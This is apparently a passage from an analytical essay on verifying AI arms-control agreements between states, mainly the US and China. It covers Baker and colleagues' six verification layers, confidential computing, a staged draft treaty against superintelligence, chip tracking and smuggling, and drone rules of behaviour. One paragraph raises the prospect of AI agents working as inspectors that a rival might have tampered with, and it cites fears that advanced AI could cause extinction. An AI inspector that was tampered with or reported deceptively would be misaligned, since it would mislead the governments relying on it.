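Inspecting nuclear command systems would pose the greatest security risk. Someone who learned how a launch order travels might also learn how to block it. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to link its nuclear command system with the wider network that uses AI to help commanders, so an inspector might have to examine conventional systems too.

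But the temptation to break this promise is probably low, since few leaders want a program to start a nuclear war. If undetected cheating were worth 12 instead of 40 in the example, A would need only a 17 per cent chance of detection, which ordinary spying might provide. The temptation would be higher for a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders. Such a government could show visitors that two officers must turn keys on a circuit that no computer controls, but a rival could still suspect a hidden way around that circuit.

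Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify because armies have more reason to break them. A software update could remove the need for an operator's approval as soon as inspectors left. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking the code, and they might learn how a drone recognises a tank and so how to disguise one. Combat provides better evidence, but only after an army has broken the limit. For example, a drone that keeps chasing moving vehicles after jamming has cut its radio link is probably steering itself.

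States could instead count the vehicles and ignore the software. A cap on large uncrewed submarines, for example, would cover both remotely controlled and autonomous ones, so nobody would have to tell them apart. But armed forces would also give up systems that nobody wanted to ban. In an extreme version that Coe and Vaynman mention, the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars. This would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it might have harmed their civilian economies too much.

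### Six layers of checks on large-scale AI

Large-scale AI leaves the most physical evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could verify rules on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. The owners would declare their data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

- the declarations are true;
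- the declared work obeys the rules;
- the declared data centres do no other large-scale work;
- no large data centres are missing from the declarations.

A cheating state needs only one gap, so the whole system is roughly as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think each could eventually cover all four points.

| Layer | What it would check | What existed in 2025 | What it still needed |
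|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that each chip ran | Versions from Nvidia, Huawei and others | Features that a hostile state can't break, and perhaps millions of new chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Early proposals | Methods of analysis and, for the best version, redesigned equipment beside the chips |
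| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, with trusted computers rerunning samples of it | Experimental methods for rerunning training | Suitable sensors, better estimates of power use and defences against faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Established practice in other fields | Confidence that employees would speak up |
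| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Established practice in other fields | Confidence that interviewers would notice lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations, through spying, interception and hacking | Working agencies | Confidence that they would find a well-hidden project |

States could therefore start with the people-based layers of verification, while the technical ones need years of work. The security features inside chips seem most useful in theory because they record exactly what a chip does, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features in other products. A hardware flaw may also be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

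#### Protecting secrets

Like the factory sensor used for missiles, the technical layers are meant to answer one question about an AI system and reveal little else. One method, confidential computing, lets two parties encrypt their data so that only a program they have both approved can read it. The owner supplies a model, the inspector supplies a test, and the chip reports whether the model passed without showing either side the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute tried this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit. A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information, while a large model takes up trillions of bits, so nobody could steal the model through the test results.

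The two states could also build a small computing centre that both guard. The inspecting state supplies and protects the computers, so it can trust the results. The state under inspection controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves, including the inspectors. For taps and sensors, the two states would agree on a simple public design, scan the devices and take some apart at random to look for hidden parts.

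Human inspectors can follow up a suspicious result, but they will remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, because their memory could be erased afterwards. Each government would then have to trust an agent that the other might have trained or tampered with. Even a bare result can be sensitive. If a military model fails a test meant to rule out dangerous hacking skills, the rival learns that the model has those skills.

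#### How far the layers add up

Several mediocre verification methods may be good enough when combined. If three methods each independently catch a violation 40 per cent of the time, together they catch it 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), just above the 75 per cent that A needed.

But a secret data centre can defeat several layers of verification at once, because nobody would have fitted taps or power meters in it. Inspectors would have to rely on tracking each chip from the factory, on locks that stop a chip working without approval, or on informants. A large project has many potential informants: OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. However, a military project could use a much smaller and more carefully vetted team, and AI is reducing the number of people needed.

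The six layers also miss much of military AI, since small systems are often enough for narrow military tasks, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

### A staged agreement between Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that relies on this kind of verification. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their main aim is to stop anyone from building such AI, but the treaty's limits would apply to armies as well as companies.

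The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit many leading models already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored building. The United States and China would lead the governing council. The treaty would also restrict research that could make powerful AI possible with fewer chips.

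Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital services. Both countries start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, warn each other before major training runs, and confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems and the location of their data centres each year.
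3. They negotiate limits and test methods of verifying them.
4. The full treaty takes effect and other countries join.

Two later stages would use the pause to make advanced AI safe and then introduce it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although they have not made the promises in the first stage.

The gradual approach is sensible because the early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. The trade-off is severe in the later stages. The draft treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if they had credible evidence of a dangerous project. A government that disclosed where its data centres were would give its rival a list of targets and a legal argument for attacking them. Disclosure might still be possible, since Baker and colleagues point out that the United States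 and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both had weapons that could survive an attack on those bases, while a country might not be able to replace its largest data centres during a war.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and that neither government is worried enough to accept it. If AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a state that cheated would also endanger itself, so much weaker verification might be enough. But a government that sees advanced AI mainly as a source of military power would have a strong reason to cheat.

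### Finding the chips

Any limit on large-scale AI depends on knowing where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that states could track new chips and supervise known data centres even under strict limits, but that hidden sites would be the first serious weakness. The paper cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers would find more.

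Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s would use about a tenth of that power, and by the draft treaty's figures it could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. A looser limit would be easier to enforce, because if the treaty banned only runs above 10²⁶ calculations, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach that limit.

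That advantage would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so an ability that required 10,000 chips would require about 1,100 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated a sixfold improvement each year, which would reduce the number to about 280.

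Smuggling makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even the lower number would fill a hundred hidden sites of 1,000 chips each, and the buyers are unlikely to declare the chips.

Chips made in China create a different gap, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover what Huawei sells at home. Inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories, whose progress the United States is trying to slow. Beijing could reasonably fear that American officials would use the count to tighten export controls. In the example's terms, those controls raise China's security cost and may rule out a deal that was otherwise possible.

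Mistrust of American technology does the most damage to verification mechanisms inside the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for verification between the United States and China, because whoever designs a chip could hide a way to spy on it or switch it off. External taps and sensors avoid part of the problem because the two countries could design them together and attach them to Chinese chips as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without any processor that both sides have to trust. The recording would still need analysis to show whether the work inside the data centre obeyed the rules.

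*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests verifying exported chips first and using the experience for later international agreements. One of its methods measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted computer at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. This would help catch smugglers without revealing what the chip is doing.

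The method is promising, but the export controls would introduce Chinese officials to location checks as a way to deny their country chips, which might make them less willing to accept the checks in a treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that verification tools could be misused and that research on them could help cheats. A joint trial in one American and one Chinese data centre, with equipment that both countries had inspected, would better test whether they could use these methods together.

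### Notification and rules of behaviour without full verification

If limits on AI are hard to verify, states could instead regulate what their forces do. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this for technologies in the dead zone, because an outsider can often see an action without inspecting the machine behind it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly suggests limiting the weapons that states can monitor well enough and agreeing not to use the rest in dangerous ways.

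If two navies agree on how close armed drones may come to each other's ships, a crew can measure the distance by radar without knowing whether a person or a program is flying the drone. A state can also partly check the advance notice a rival gives. If a government announces an exercise with 200 drones and its neighbour counts 600, the neighbour knows that something is wrong.

Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That is tolerable if a drone comes too close but not if a program launches a nuclear missile. Rules of behaviour can make accidents less likely and still not slow an arms race.

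American sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) object more broadly that the US government is reluctant to call out cheating because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps following agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The slow response to Soviet violations of the biological weapons ban supports this view. An unverified promise can do more harm than having no promise if it persuades a government to give up something it needs.

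Most notifications and rules of behaviour carry little of that risk, because a navy that agrees on a safe distance keeps its guns and its radar. Before accepting an unverified promise, a government could ask what it would do differently if it believed the promise. A government that would dismantle a weapon or stop watching for an attack needs inspectors, but one that would only wait another minute before shooting at an unfamiliar drone can accept the promise and keep its radar on.
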